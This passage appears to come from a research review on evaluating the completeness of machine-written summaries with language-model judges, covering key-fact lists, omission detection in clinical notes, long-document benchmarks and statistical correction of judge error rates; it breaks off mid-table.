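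*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) examined completeness separately and found that models gave their own summaries higher scores than other models did. Each judge also extracted its own list of claims from the article, so it may have favored its own summaries by listing the kinds of facts it tends to include in them. Some judges also divided the text more finely than others. GPT-4o listed about 22 claims per article, and a Gemma model listed about 14. The same summary could therefore get different scores from different judges, though the ranking of the summarizing models stayed stable.

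If a model's list of key facts favors its own summaries, having people do the matching won't remove that advantage. GPT-4-turbo had the highest average completeness in UniSumEval, 66%, when scored against key facts it had proposed, though it may simply have been the best summarizer. In MSumBench, GPT-4o proposed the key facts but came fourth in English, so proposing them doesn't guarantee first place.

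### Judges and studies from 2026

In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used key-fact matching to score 50,400 conversation summaries. They report that the judge's judgments on individual facts agreed closely with people's.

Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent self-preference by using a judge that was not among the 28 models whose summaries it scored. Their main judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, but the 28 included two earlier DeepSeek models. The judge never scored its own summaries, but it could still have favored those from the two related models.

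A small medical test also found close agreement. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), five clinicians each checked four matching decisions and agreed with 19 of the 20 (95%). With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%. Each clinician reviewed a different hospital admission, so the test didn't measure how often clinicians disagree with each other. The clinicians also rated how well a model had extracted the facts from a finished discharge summary, giving it 4.8 out of 5 on average. This shows that the model could divide a text into facts, but it doesn't show whether the model could choose the important facts from a patient's record.

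Other recent work compares judges only with each other. *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a study of summaries of long documents with images, found that GPT-4o's and GPT-5's rankings of 24 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.910 for completeness and 0.704 for accuracy. A developer could probably replace one judge with the other without changing the completeness ranking much. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that either agrees with people.

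### What counts as a human judgment?

In REALSumm, UniSumEval and MSumBench, the human completeness scores come from people marking which key facts on a given list the summary contained, not from their opinions of how complete it was. FineSurE does the same task with the same list. A high correlation with the human scores therefore shows that the model is good at matching facts, but hardly tests whether those facts are the important ones.

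Suppose the list for the Alder Bridge notice had only two facts, that the bridge opened in 1931 and that it appears on the town's coat of arms. Crowd workers and a model would both find these facts in the summary and give it 100%. They would also agree on summaries that contained only one of the facts, or neither. Their scores could therefore correlate perfectly over many summaries without measuring whether the summaries told residents about the closure.

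People review some lists of key facts before using them, but they may check only a small share of the facts. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro extracted the facts and then reconsidered them, and people reviewed only the ones it had rejected. They restored 1,659 of these, so no one checked the other 94% of the 27,631 facts on the final lists.

To test the choice of facts as well, researchers would need to compare key-fact scores with ratings from people who hadn't seen the list. Few such comparisons exist, and the correlations are mostly lower. Check-Eval's scores correlated at 0.50 with SummEval's relevance ratings. ARC's scores correlated at about 0.6 with experts' ratings of legal summaries, but people had chosen the important arguments in advance.

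Free ratings are a noisier standard, so a lower correlation doesn't always mean the judge is worse. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports correlations of 0.40 to 0.54 with human relevance ratings on SummEval for seven holistic judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families. G-Eval with GPT-4 had reached 0.55 in 2023, measured by Spearman rather than Pearson correlation. If several newer models do no better, inconsistency in the human ratings may be limiting the correlations.

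*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also compares language-model judges with crowd workers' free ratings on five collections of texts, and reports no systematic errors in how the judges ranked the systems. But these judges gave ratings too, so the result doesn't validate key-fact scores.

Experts who rate completeness freely may penalize faults that a list of key facts would not capture. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists scored 40 summaries of medical research, ten by experts and 30 by language models. Five specialists scored each summary without knowing who had written it. They started from 10 points for completeness and took off one for each missing concept, incomplete statement or missing key reference. The experts' summaries averaged 8.86, and the three models' averages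 ranged from 7.86 to 8.40.

A typical key-fact list would include the missing concepts, but probably not the missing references. A judge using the list might also count an incomplete statement as a full match, for example if a summary named the right drug without the dose. The specialists commented that they valued medication doses and good references. Lozano and colleagues didn't test an automatic judge, but their 200 expert assessments would make a good test for one, provided the judge chose the key facts itself without seeing what the specialists had found missing.

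## Does listing the facts help a judge notice what is missing?

A judge that has both the source and the summary could in theory find an omission by comparing the two texts, without a list of facts. But language models have been much worse at spotting deletions than additions.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A simple program could solve the task, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 71.2%.

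The researchers then inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of deleting anything, and asked three of the models to find them. All three scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The same models had scored between 30% and 74% on poems and between 29% and 36% on code when looking for deletions. The comparison is a little unfair, since a sentence about Harry Potter looks out of place in a computer program, while a poem with a line missing may still read normally. But omissions in summaries are also hard to notice.

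Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other words in its input as it processes each one. The model computes a "key" for every word and gives the most weight to the words whose keys best match a query computed from the current word. It can give weight to an inserted line this way, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the edited copy to match.

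To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look. A judge of summaries can't use the same remedy, because putting the markers in the right places requires already knowing what is missing.

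A newer model does far better on simple texts. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) presents a format for describing benchmarks so that software agents can rerun them, and includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. On code it scored 45% with the original prompt and 23% with a more general one, mainly because of false alarms. With the original prompt it found over 99% of the deleted lines, but it listed about 13 lines per example when fewer than four were missing. In the first run, the model often failed to follow its instructions on long prompts, so the researchers had to split the work into batches and repeat faulty ones to get these results. The results still show that attention does not make it impossible to find deleted lines.

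Judging a summary is harder than finding deleted lines, because most of the source is missing on purpose and the rest is reworded.

### A reviewer has to think of the missing item

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why missing items are harder to notice than wrong ones. The paper studies answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that graders use. A reviewer can question a wrong item because it is on the page, but to question a missing item, the reviewer first has to think of it, which is the same work as writing the key. This explanation doesn't depend on how models work internally, so it applies to people as well.

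In one experiment, each answer key listed words with a particular meaning. The researchers either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, then asked a model to correct the key. Two small models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5%, but it also added an average of more than five unwanted words to keys that were already correct.

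GPT-5.1 seemed to do much better on an easier version, in which it saw all 15 candidate words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 beat indiscriminate editing by 30 points on wrong words but only nine on missing words, and the nine-point difference could be due to chance.

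With a list of key facts, the judge can answer specific questions, such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?", instead of having to think of what might be missing. But the model that writes the list still has to think of every fact on it. Without reasoning, models from 3 to 72 billion parameters were much better at judging whether a single word fitted a rule (F1 of 0.60 to 0.77) than at listing all the words that did (0.26 to 0.48). With reasoning, GPT-5.1 did almost equally well at both.

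### A benchmark of clinical notes with one fact removed

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested closed checks on clinical notes, which summarize transcripts of medical consultations. They first corrected each note against a list of facts from its transcript. They then made copies with one flaw each, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering something in 202. The 112 corrected notes, one per consultation, serve as "clean twins" for comparison.

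Models checked that each removed fact was gone, or remained only to the intended degree, and that the note still read naturally. They rejected 92 of 277 attempted removals. In 150 of the 293 omissions, nothing of the fact remains. In the others, a fragment or restatement of it remains elsewhere in the note.

The first of the study's two measures is a paired score, the share of pairs in which a judge rates the flawed note below its unflawed version, with a tie counting as half. One judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs, the same in 63% and higher in 10%, so its paired score was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or 0.585. A judge that guessed would get 0.5.

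The second measure is closer to real use, where there is no clean version of the same note for comparison. The judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it. Detection is the share of notes with an omission that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean notes that it flags. Fox and colleagues call detection usable if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance would explain and the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

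They built eight holistic judges on a GPT model, one for each combination of three choices: whether to check only faithfulness or completeness too, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or ask eight times and combine the answers.

| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
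|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Faithfulness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Both | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Both | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
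| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The paired scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Judges did a little better when the missing fact was important. The best judge scored 0.683 for critical facts, such as a drug allergy, and 0.568 for peripheral ones. None of the eight judges was usable on single notes. The two that flagged about 40% of the omissions also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

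People may not share the models' difficulty in noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and false statements at similar rates. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of model also matters. With a Gemini model, two of the eight designs still did much worse on omissions (0.551 and 0.683) than on added or altered content (0.951 and 0.961). But the better of the two flagged about 20% of the omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, which is usable. The GPT judges had to answer without reasoning, while the Gemini model's reasoning can't be turned off, so the improvement could have come from the model or from the reasoning.

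### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

Changing how the judge was asked made only a modest difference. On average, adding completeness to the instructions raised the paired score for omissions by 0.052, asking for a score instead of yes or no raised it by 0.053, and asking eight times raised it by 0.036. None of these changes made the judge usable for detecting omissions in a single note. When the yes/no judges also had to check completeness, they flagged many more notes of both kinds.

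Fox and colleagues also tried rewording the prompt of a faithfulness judge they use in production. The original prompt said omissions were not errors. Deleting that line slightly lowered detection, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. This was the only rewording that improved detection without increasing false alarms, but the false-alarm rate was still above their limit, and the paired score was only 0.556.

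The next experiment used GEPA, a method that has a language model rewrite a prompt after reading about its mistakes, then keeps the versions that score better. For the best holistic judge, the selected rewrite improved the paired score by 0.004 on consultations that the optimizer had not seen. A rewrite for a judge that checked facts one at a time gained 5.2 points on the sample used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on new consultations. The selection sample had only 20 consultations, too few to show whether a prompt was better or had scored well by chance.

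In an earlier optimization run, the winning prompt instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The optimizer had arrived at the key-fact method by itself. But the researchers had turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, which left too little space to follow the instruction. Under those conditions, the prompt was no better than the others.

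### How much comes from the list?

Fox and colleagues tested what the list contributes by comparing holistic judges with a two-stage method. The method is similar to FineSurE, except that a model extracts the facts, about 39 per note, from the transcript without seeing the note.

They made the comparison on 131 omission pairs from 47 consultations that they had kept out of the prompt optimization:

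| What the judge gets and does | Paired score, omissions | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain holistic prompt | 0.570 | 3 |
| Holistic prompt with a list of facts | 0.634 | 1 |
| Holistic prompt with a larger reasoning budget | 0.670 | 3 |
| Holistic prompt with both | 0.699 | 1 |
| Closed check of each fact, no reasoning | 0.786 | 3 |

The plain judge and the closed checks differ by 0.216. The list alone closes about 30% of that gap, the reasoning budget closes 46%, and the two together close 60%. On REALSumm, by contrast, giving G-Eval the key facts closed more than half of its gap to FineSurE.

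The 30% is uncertain because the judge with the list ran only once and the plain judge's three runs ranged from 0.508 to 0.603, so much of the difference could be noise. The lists also differed: the holistic judge got an average of 37.6 facts that another model had already screened, while the closed checks used 39.2 unscreened ones. The difference in lists probably doesn't fully explain the advantage of closed checks over the best holistic setup, but a fully controlled test would use the same list for both.

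Closed checks probably help partly because counting facts allows finer scores than a single rating. Even with the list of facts, the holistic judge gave only four different scores to 198 notes, so it could detect a missing fact and still give the note the same score as its twin.

Judges that checked specific facts scored higher on omissions than a judge that rated general criteria. On the full benchmark, a G-Eval judge, which rates several qualities separately, scored 0.568 for omissions. A judge with a checklist of about 25 items from the transcript scored 0.647, and a simple method that checked about 62 facts scored 0.817. But more facts don't always help. On the 131 omission pairs, the method with about 62 facts scored 0.801, which was within the range of scores from the three runs with about 39 facts.

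### From verdicts to a warning

A hospital can't use a paired score of 0.786 to decide which notes to send back. Flagging every note below some completeness threshold is also unreliable, because one missing fact barely lowers the average. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

Suppose a judge checks two notes, each against its own list of 38 facts. The first note omits only a penicillin allergy, so its completeness is 37/38, or 97.4%. The second omits the patient's job and the name of a previous clinic, so it scores 36/38, or 94.7%. Any threshold that flags the first note also flags the second, though only the missing allergy is dangerous.

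Fox and colleagues therefore used a simpler rule, which flags a note if any critical fact is absent, whatever the overall percentage. They applied it in a three-stage version of their method that removes weak facts from the list, grades the rest by severity and rechecks any that seem absent. On the full benchmark, the rule caught 72 of the 293 omissions (24.6%) and flagged three of the 112 clean notes (2.7%). It caught 39.7% of the omissions of critical facts.

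On the 47 consultations kept out of prompt optimization, the rule caught 20.6% of omissions, while a completeness threshold on the average of the same verdicts caught 7.6%, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1%. FineSurE's completeness score is also an average, so a developer who wants to catch individual bad summaries should keep the verdicts on single facts as well as the percentage.

The researchers thought of the rule after seeing these verdicts, which could make it look better than it is, but it also caught 27.8% of the 162 omissions that played no part in its design. Extending the rule to less important facts raised detection to 59.0% but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. The rule also depends on how severity is graded. When a physician on the research team graded ten facts that had triggered it, only one seemed critical at first and six after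 further review, though all ten were clinically relevant.

The prompt GEPA found earlier is a cheaper alternative to the three-stage method. With a larger reasoning budget, the judge could list the facts and check them in a single call. It gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored below 10 in at least two of three runs. This caught 36.9% of omissions, including 58.9% of the critical ones, with 6.2% false alarms. A call costs about $0.05 per note, compared with $0.45 for the three-stage method. But this prompt gives only a score, while the three-stage method names the missing fact and quotes the transcript.

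Listing the facts first may not be what makes the single-call prompt work. Given the same reasoning budget, the plain holistic prompt had almost the same paired score (0.670, compared with 0.669). Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the holistic prompt could also produce useful warnings with a suitable threshold. With the Gemini model, the three-stage method also had only a small advantage over a holistic judge. At 2.1% false alarms, the three-stage method caught 22.1% of omissions and the holistic judge caught 16.5%.

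Neither method catches most omissions, even in this controlled test. The three-stage method is also poor at spotting false additions, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any facts from the note. It had a paired score of 0.661 for added or altered content, compared with 0.978 for the single-call prompt. A system that relies on the three-stage method needs a separate faithfulness check.

The thresholds did not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products that write up consultations. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174. The three-stage method flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single-call prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers adjusted the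 single-call prompt's threshold, it flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The best holistic judge, whose threshold they didn't adjust, flagged 29.9% and 9.8%.

The three-stage method flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a verified omission. For 34 of those 45, it named the fact that the panel had found missing, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

### Is the test circular?

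The three-stage method resembles the way Fox and colleagues built the benchmark. In both, a model lists facts from the transcript and checks whether they are in the note, and the same model extracted the facts each time. The method might therefore do well because it shares the benchmark's definition of an omission rather than because it finds what a clinician would consider missing.

The researchers reply that the simple method with 62 facts did just as well, even though it used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts. They also say their extraction method recovered nearly all the facts on lists that people had written. These replies make it unlikely that the result depends on a particular prompt or model, but they don't fully answer the objection, because the simple method also treats an omission as a transcript fact missing from the summary.

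A test with a physician addresses the question more directly. The researchers selected ten notes, each from a different consultation, on which the three-stage method and the best holistic judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which judge had said what or whether anyone had edited the note, and could decline to decide. The physician agreed with the three-stage method in all ten cases. If each verdict were a coin flip, all ten would favor the same judge about once in 500 tries.

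Omissions in the notes included an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin and a positive Murphy's sign, an examination finding that suggests an inflamed gallbladder. But with ten notes, the true rate of agreement could be as low as 72%. The physician was one of the paper's authors and had helped design the study. Because the test covers only disagreements, it doesn't measure omissions that both judges missed, which are a large share of the total. Independent clinicians would need to mark omissions in ordinary notes, without a list from the researchers, to settle whether the benchmark measures what matters to them.

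Fox and colleagues also cite an independent study in which holistic judges performed close to chance on clinical completeness. This finding supports their claim about holistic judges, but the study's results for checklists are less encouraging.

### When the judge has no source to list from

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested judges on chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. An answer was incomplete if it left out information that a patient needed to stay safe. The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini. They were tested with three kinds of rubric: a 3-point scale, a more detailed 5-point scale and a checklist written for each question.

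The answers came from two collections, MedExpert and HealthBench. For MedExpert, clinicians had checked 540 answers for omissions and graded the severity of those they found. They found 34% of the answers incomplete. HealthBench provided 1,281 answers with criteria written by clinicians, but GPT-4.1 decided whether the answers met these criteria, so the "clinician" scores for HealthBench also depend on a model.

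DeLucia and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, with ties counting as half. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judges would have saved clinicians almost no work, because catching 90% of the incomplete answers would still have meant reviewing at least 90% of all answers.

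Adding examples to the prompt often made judges flag more answers as incomplete, but did not consistently make them better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. With the 3-point scale on HealthBench, Llama found 4% of incomplete answers without examples and 47% with them. Its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.63, but GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

The checklist results depended on who wrote the list. On HealthBench, where the judges used the clinicians' criteria, AUC was 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues excluded these figures as circular, because GPT-4.1 had produced the reference scores with the same criteria. The figures still show that models can agree on whether an answer meets a given list. On MedExpert, a model wrote the checklist for each question, with two similar HealthBench questions as examples, and AUC dropped to 0.50 or 0.51.

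Listing the facts doesn't automatically help a judge find omissions. In the clinical-note study, the model could take its facts from a transcript. When a model has only a patient's question, which contains little of what a good answer should include, it has to supply the rest from its medical knowledge and decide what matters for safety. The checklists written this way evidently didn't match what clinicians considered important.

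The judges and clinicians also tended to notice different omissions. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they gave the same main reason in only about a quarter of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45% and had nothing in common in 30%. GPT-5 Mini compared the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

In one example, a pregnant patient asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge objected that it didn't mention warning signs or conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Both called the answer incomplete, but a system that rewrote it to address the judge's objections would still leave out the warning that the clinician wanted.

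## What goes wrong on long or dense sources?

A long report or legal file gives a judge too much material to build a good list of key facts from. Suppose a judge has to check a one-page summary of a 60-page engineering report on Alder Bridge. The model that lists the key facts may miss one on page 41, or it may list far more facts than fit on one page. The more facts it lists, the more of them the judge will match wrongly, and the less a single dangerous omission will lower the average score.

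### The list outgrows the summary

A longer list of key facts lowers the score of a summary of fixed length. A hypothetical summary with room for 12 facts, all of them on the list, scores 75% (12/16) against a list of 16 key facts but 20% (12/60) against a list of 60, however well the writer chose the 12. The longer list also makes the score less sensitive to any one fact. Omitting one fact lowers the score by 12.5 points on a list of eight, but by only 2.6 points on a list of 38.

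In UniSumEval, completeness falls steeply on long sources. Lee and colleagues call a domain short if its texts average fewer than 900 words. These are the average human scores for summaries by nine models from 2024 or earlier:

| Source | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, not dialogue | 67.0% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| Long, not dialogue | 31.7% | 67.7% | 93.1% |
| Short dialogue | 56.0% | 77.7% | 91.0% |
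| Long dialogue | 44.8% | 73.1% | 88.0% |

Even GPT-4-turbo, which had the highest completeness overall, fell from 79.3% on short non-dialogue texts to 45.0% on long ones.

An average summary contained roughly five key facts whether the text was short or long, although the lists had about eight for a short text and 14 for a long one. Summaries of long texts were also less concise. Nearly a third of the sentences in summaries of long non-dialogue texts contained no key fact, so lack of room can't fully explain the omissions. Either the models included unimportant details, or those sentences contained important facts that the lists, which were limited to 20 facts, had left out.

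Fahimi and colleagues found a similar gap with their long lists. The eight models averaged 6% to 20% on contracts and 31% to 57% on short software screenshots. A holistic judge scored the same contract summaries between 0.71 and 0.89 out of 1 for completeness. Both methods ranked GPT-4o's contract summaries last and GPT-4.1-mini's first, but neither score shows whether a summary is good enough to use.

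To account for limited space, they label each fact as a main point or a supporting detail and calculate a "fact preservation score":

$$\text{FPS}=\frac{M_s}{M_c}\times\left(1-\frac{S_s}{S_c}\right)$$

*M<sub>c</sub>* and *S<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of main and supporting facts on the list, and *M<sub>s</sub>* and *S<sub>s</sub>* are the numbers of those facts in the summary. The second factor penalizes detail, so a summary with every main and supporting fact scores zero.

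This scoring can favor the less complete summary. One screenshot, of a computer's camera settings, has four main facts and three supporting ones. A summary that includes two main facts and leaves out two supporting ones scores 2/4 × 2/3, or 0.33. GPT-4o's summary includes three main facts but leaves out only one supporting fact, so it scores 3/4 × 1/3, or 0.25. The share of main facts alone, which Fahimi and colleagues also calculate, is a better guide to what is missing.

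Holistic judges also have trouble when summaries must be short. One judge gave five models overall ratings between 9.1 and 9.4 out of 10 for summarizing single documents, but between 4.2 and 6.8 for summarizing groups of related documents in 100 words. Its ratings for freedom from invented content fell by about five points. Fahimi and colleagues think the judge counted omitted details as unsupported claims, though they didn't run a controlled test of this. The model that broke the 100-word limit most often got the highest overall rating.

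### Dividing a long source into chunks

Another way to keep the list in proportion is to ask for a summary of only one part or aspect of the source. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, did this with 16 novels averaging 101,000 tokens. Their method, HAMLET, has four steps:

1. A program cuts each novel into chunks of 4,000 tokens that don't overlap.
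2. GPT-4o arranges the key facts of each chunk in two trees, one about meaning and one about plot. The root of a tree is a theme, the branches are subtopics, and the leaves are details.
3. GPT-4o checks that each fact is faithful to the chunk, objective and significant. The program deletes any fact that fails, along with the facts that depended on it.
4. GPT-4o writes a question for each tree. The model under test reads the whole novel and answers the question with a short summary, and a judge matches the answer to the facts in that tree.

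This produced 22,333 key facts, or about 1,400 per novel. A short summary could contain only a small share of them, but each answer is checked only against its own tree, which has about 27 facts on average.

Working with chunks also makes the judge more accurate. On 600 sampled decisions about whether an answer contained a key fact, GPT-4o agreed with a panel of three experts 98.1% of the time, while the majority vote of three crowd workers agreed with the panel 86.8% of the time. The benefit is clearest for faithfulness, because the judge needs the source to check it. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 91.6% of sentences when it had only the relevant chunk, and on 52.9% when it had the whole novel.

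Other long sources cause similar problems for judges that read them in full. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a language model's ratings of accuracy, rather than completeness, correlated with human judgments at a Kendall's tau of 0.22 on government reports and −0.35 on scientific papers. Matching key facts to the summary avoids this difficulty, but the facts still have to be extracted from the long source.

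HAMLET also shows which kinds of facts the summaries omit. These are the ranges of average completeness for six models from 2024:

| Level | Facts about meaning | Facts about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Root (theme) | 76–90% | 77–95% |
| Branch (subtopic) | 43–54% | 43–64% |
| Leaf (detail) | 11–27% | 15–38% |

Across all levels, the models averaged between 33% and 40%. That average doesn't show that the summaries usually included the theme. Answer length had almost no correlation with completeness (−0.07), so the models didn't omit facts simply because their answers were too short.

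Deng and colleagues had experts check the filter's decisions on 1,185 facts. The experts agreed with about 99% of its decisions that a fact was faithful to the chunk, but they judged 10% of the facts it accepted as significant too minor to belong on the list. They reviewed only facts that GPT-4o had proposed, so the check can't show how many important facts GPT-4o missed. The test in which models recovered 646 of 650 facts doesn't settle this either, because its sources were single medical consultations.

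Some facts depend on information from more than one chunk. Suppose page 12 of the bridge report says the damaged bridge can carry at most five tonnes, and page 48 says the town's ambulances weigh six tonnes. Residents need to know that ambulances can't cross, but a model that reads the two pages separately can't infer this. It also can't tell whether a detail that matters within one chunk matters to the whole report. If several chunks repeat the same fact, the final list may include it several times and give it too much weight. A second pass over the combined list could remove duplicates, but it could find the ambulance problem only if the first pass had listed both numbers.

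### Matching errors add up

The judge's mistakes can distort the score even when they are rare. Let *c* be the true share of key facts that a summary contains. The judge marks a fact that is in the summary as present with probability *s*, and it wrongly marks a missing fact as present with probability *f*. On average, its completeness score will be:

$$\text{expected score}=cs+(1-c)f$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives this formula for yes/no judges in general. To continue the invented example, let *s* be 0.95 and *f* be 0.10. The summary with 12 of 60 facts should score 20%, but the judge credits about 11.4 of the 12 present facts and 4.8 of the 48 missing ones, for a score of 27%. With the 16-fact list, the same judge credits about 11.4 facts correctly and 0.4 wrongly, for a score of 74% instead of 75%. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases,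 but the long list has many more missing facts that it can wrongly credit.

If the two rates are known, the formula can run in reverse:

$$c=\frac{\text{score}-f}{s-f}$$

For a score of 0.27, the corrected score is (0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 0.20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the rates from a sample that people have labeled and reporting a confidence interval with the corrected score. The sample should contain the same kind of source as the summaries being scored, because a judge that rarely makes mistakes on news may make many on contracts. The correction applies to averages and can't show which facts the judge got wrong.

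A more accurate judge makes the problem much smaller. If GPT-4o's 98.1% accuracy in HAMLET applied equally to present and missing facts, a true completeness score of 20% would be measured as about 21%.

A rule that flags a summary when any fact seems absent is more sensitive to the judge's errors than an average is. With *s* at 0.95 and independent errors, a judge checking a complete summary will wrongly mark at least one fact as absent 34% of the time if there are eight facts, and 86% of the time if there are 38. Restricting the rule to critical facts, as the clinical-note study did, leaves fewer chances for a false alarm.

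### Are people reliable on long sources?

Annotators matching facts in UniSumEval also agreed less when the source was long. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 to 0.80 in the four short domains and 0.41 to 0.56 in the five long ones. They didn't have to read the source for this task, so its length can't have confused them directly. Summaries of long texts may be harder to match because they compress more, leaving sentences that only partly imply a fact. Difficult subject matter may also explain some of the disagreement, since three of the long domains are government reports, medical papers and science fiction.

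In MSumBench, Min and colleagues found higher annotator agreement on long government reports than in any of their other five domains, with an alpha of 0.84. The alpha in UniSumEval was 0.43 for reports from the same collection. But MSumBench's annotators, unlike UniSumEval's, saw a model's verdict on each match.

Such help could make annotators more accurate, or it could only make them agree with the same model. Lee and colleagues tested assistance with a different task, finding factual errors. Agreement between annotators (alpha) rose from 0.28 to 0.55 after they saw a model's labels, and to 0.63 after they also saw its reasons. The annotators rejected 19% of the errors that the model flagged, but the test measured their agreement rather than their accuracy.

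Min and colleagues did check the factual-error labels against those of two experts. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect sentences) was 92.8% for MSumBench and 80.1% for UniSumEval. But for that task, the annotators had read arguments from two models, one for the sentence and one against it. For matching key facts, they saw only one model's judgment, and the experts didn't check those labels. The crowd workers' 86.8% in HAMLET suggests that unaided annotators make enough mistakes for a good model to help them, but the 0.84 doesn't show that the labels are right. Experts could settle the question by matching a sample of the facts in both collections without seeing any model's verdict.

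### GAVEL-Ref: legal cases of up to 512,000 tokens

The files of a single lawsuit can be longer than several novels. Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026), in *GAVEL*, tested 12 models from 2025 on 100 civil rights cases, with 20 cases at each of five lengths from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Their judge, GAVEL-Ref, compares each summary with one by legal experts and uses the 26-item checklist from ExpertLongBench:

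1. A model lists what each of the two summaries contains for every item, along with the supporting text. An item can have several values, such as three remedies.
2. A model compares the two lists. If an item has a single value, a match earns 1 point, and a value that contains the other earns 0.5. If an item has several values, the model pairs up those that match.
3. A program pools the values from all items and calculates precision, recall (the measure of completeness) and F1.

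Suppose the expert's summary lists one judge, three remedies and four rulings. A summary that includes the right judge, two of the remedies and one ruling contains four of the eight values, so its recall is 50%. Because all the values are pooled, an item with four values counts four times as much as an item with one. Omitting the only settlement in a case may lower recall no more than omitting one of ten defendants.

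Expert summaries also contain facts that fit none of the 26 items. Dou and colleagues found such facts in 78% of them, with an average of 6.8. GAVEL-Ref compares these "residual" facts separately and also rates how closely the writing style resembles the expert's. The overall score is:

$$S=0.9\left[(1-r)\,S_{\text{checklist}}+r\,S_{\text{residual}}\right]+0.1\,S_{\text{style}}$$

Here *r* is the share of the expert's summary outside the checklist, about 11% on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.4 overall, with an F1 of 59.1% on the checklist, an F1 of 7.3% on residual facts, and 71.0 out of 100 for style. No model scored above 17.3% on residual facts, so the models' extra facts were rarely the ones the experts had included.

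ExpertLongBench used the same checklist, and its best F1 for legal summaries was 16.5%. The two figures aren't comparable, because GAVEL-Ref gives partial credit, and Dou and colleagues tested newer summarizing models and gave them the checklist in the prompt.

Recall fell for every model as the cases got longer:

| Writer | Recall, 32,000 tokens | Recall, 512,000 tokens | Words, 32,000 tokens | Words, 512,000 tokens |
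|---|---|---|---|---|
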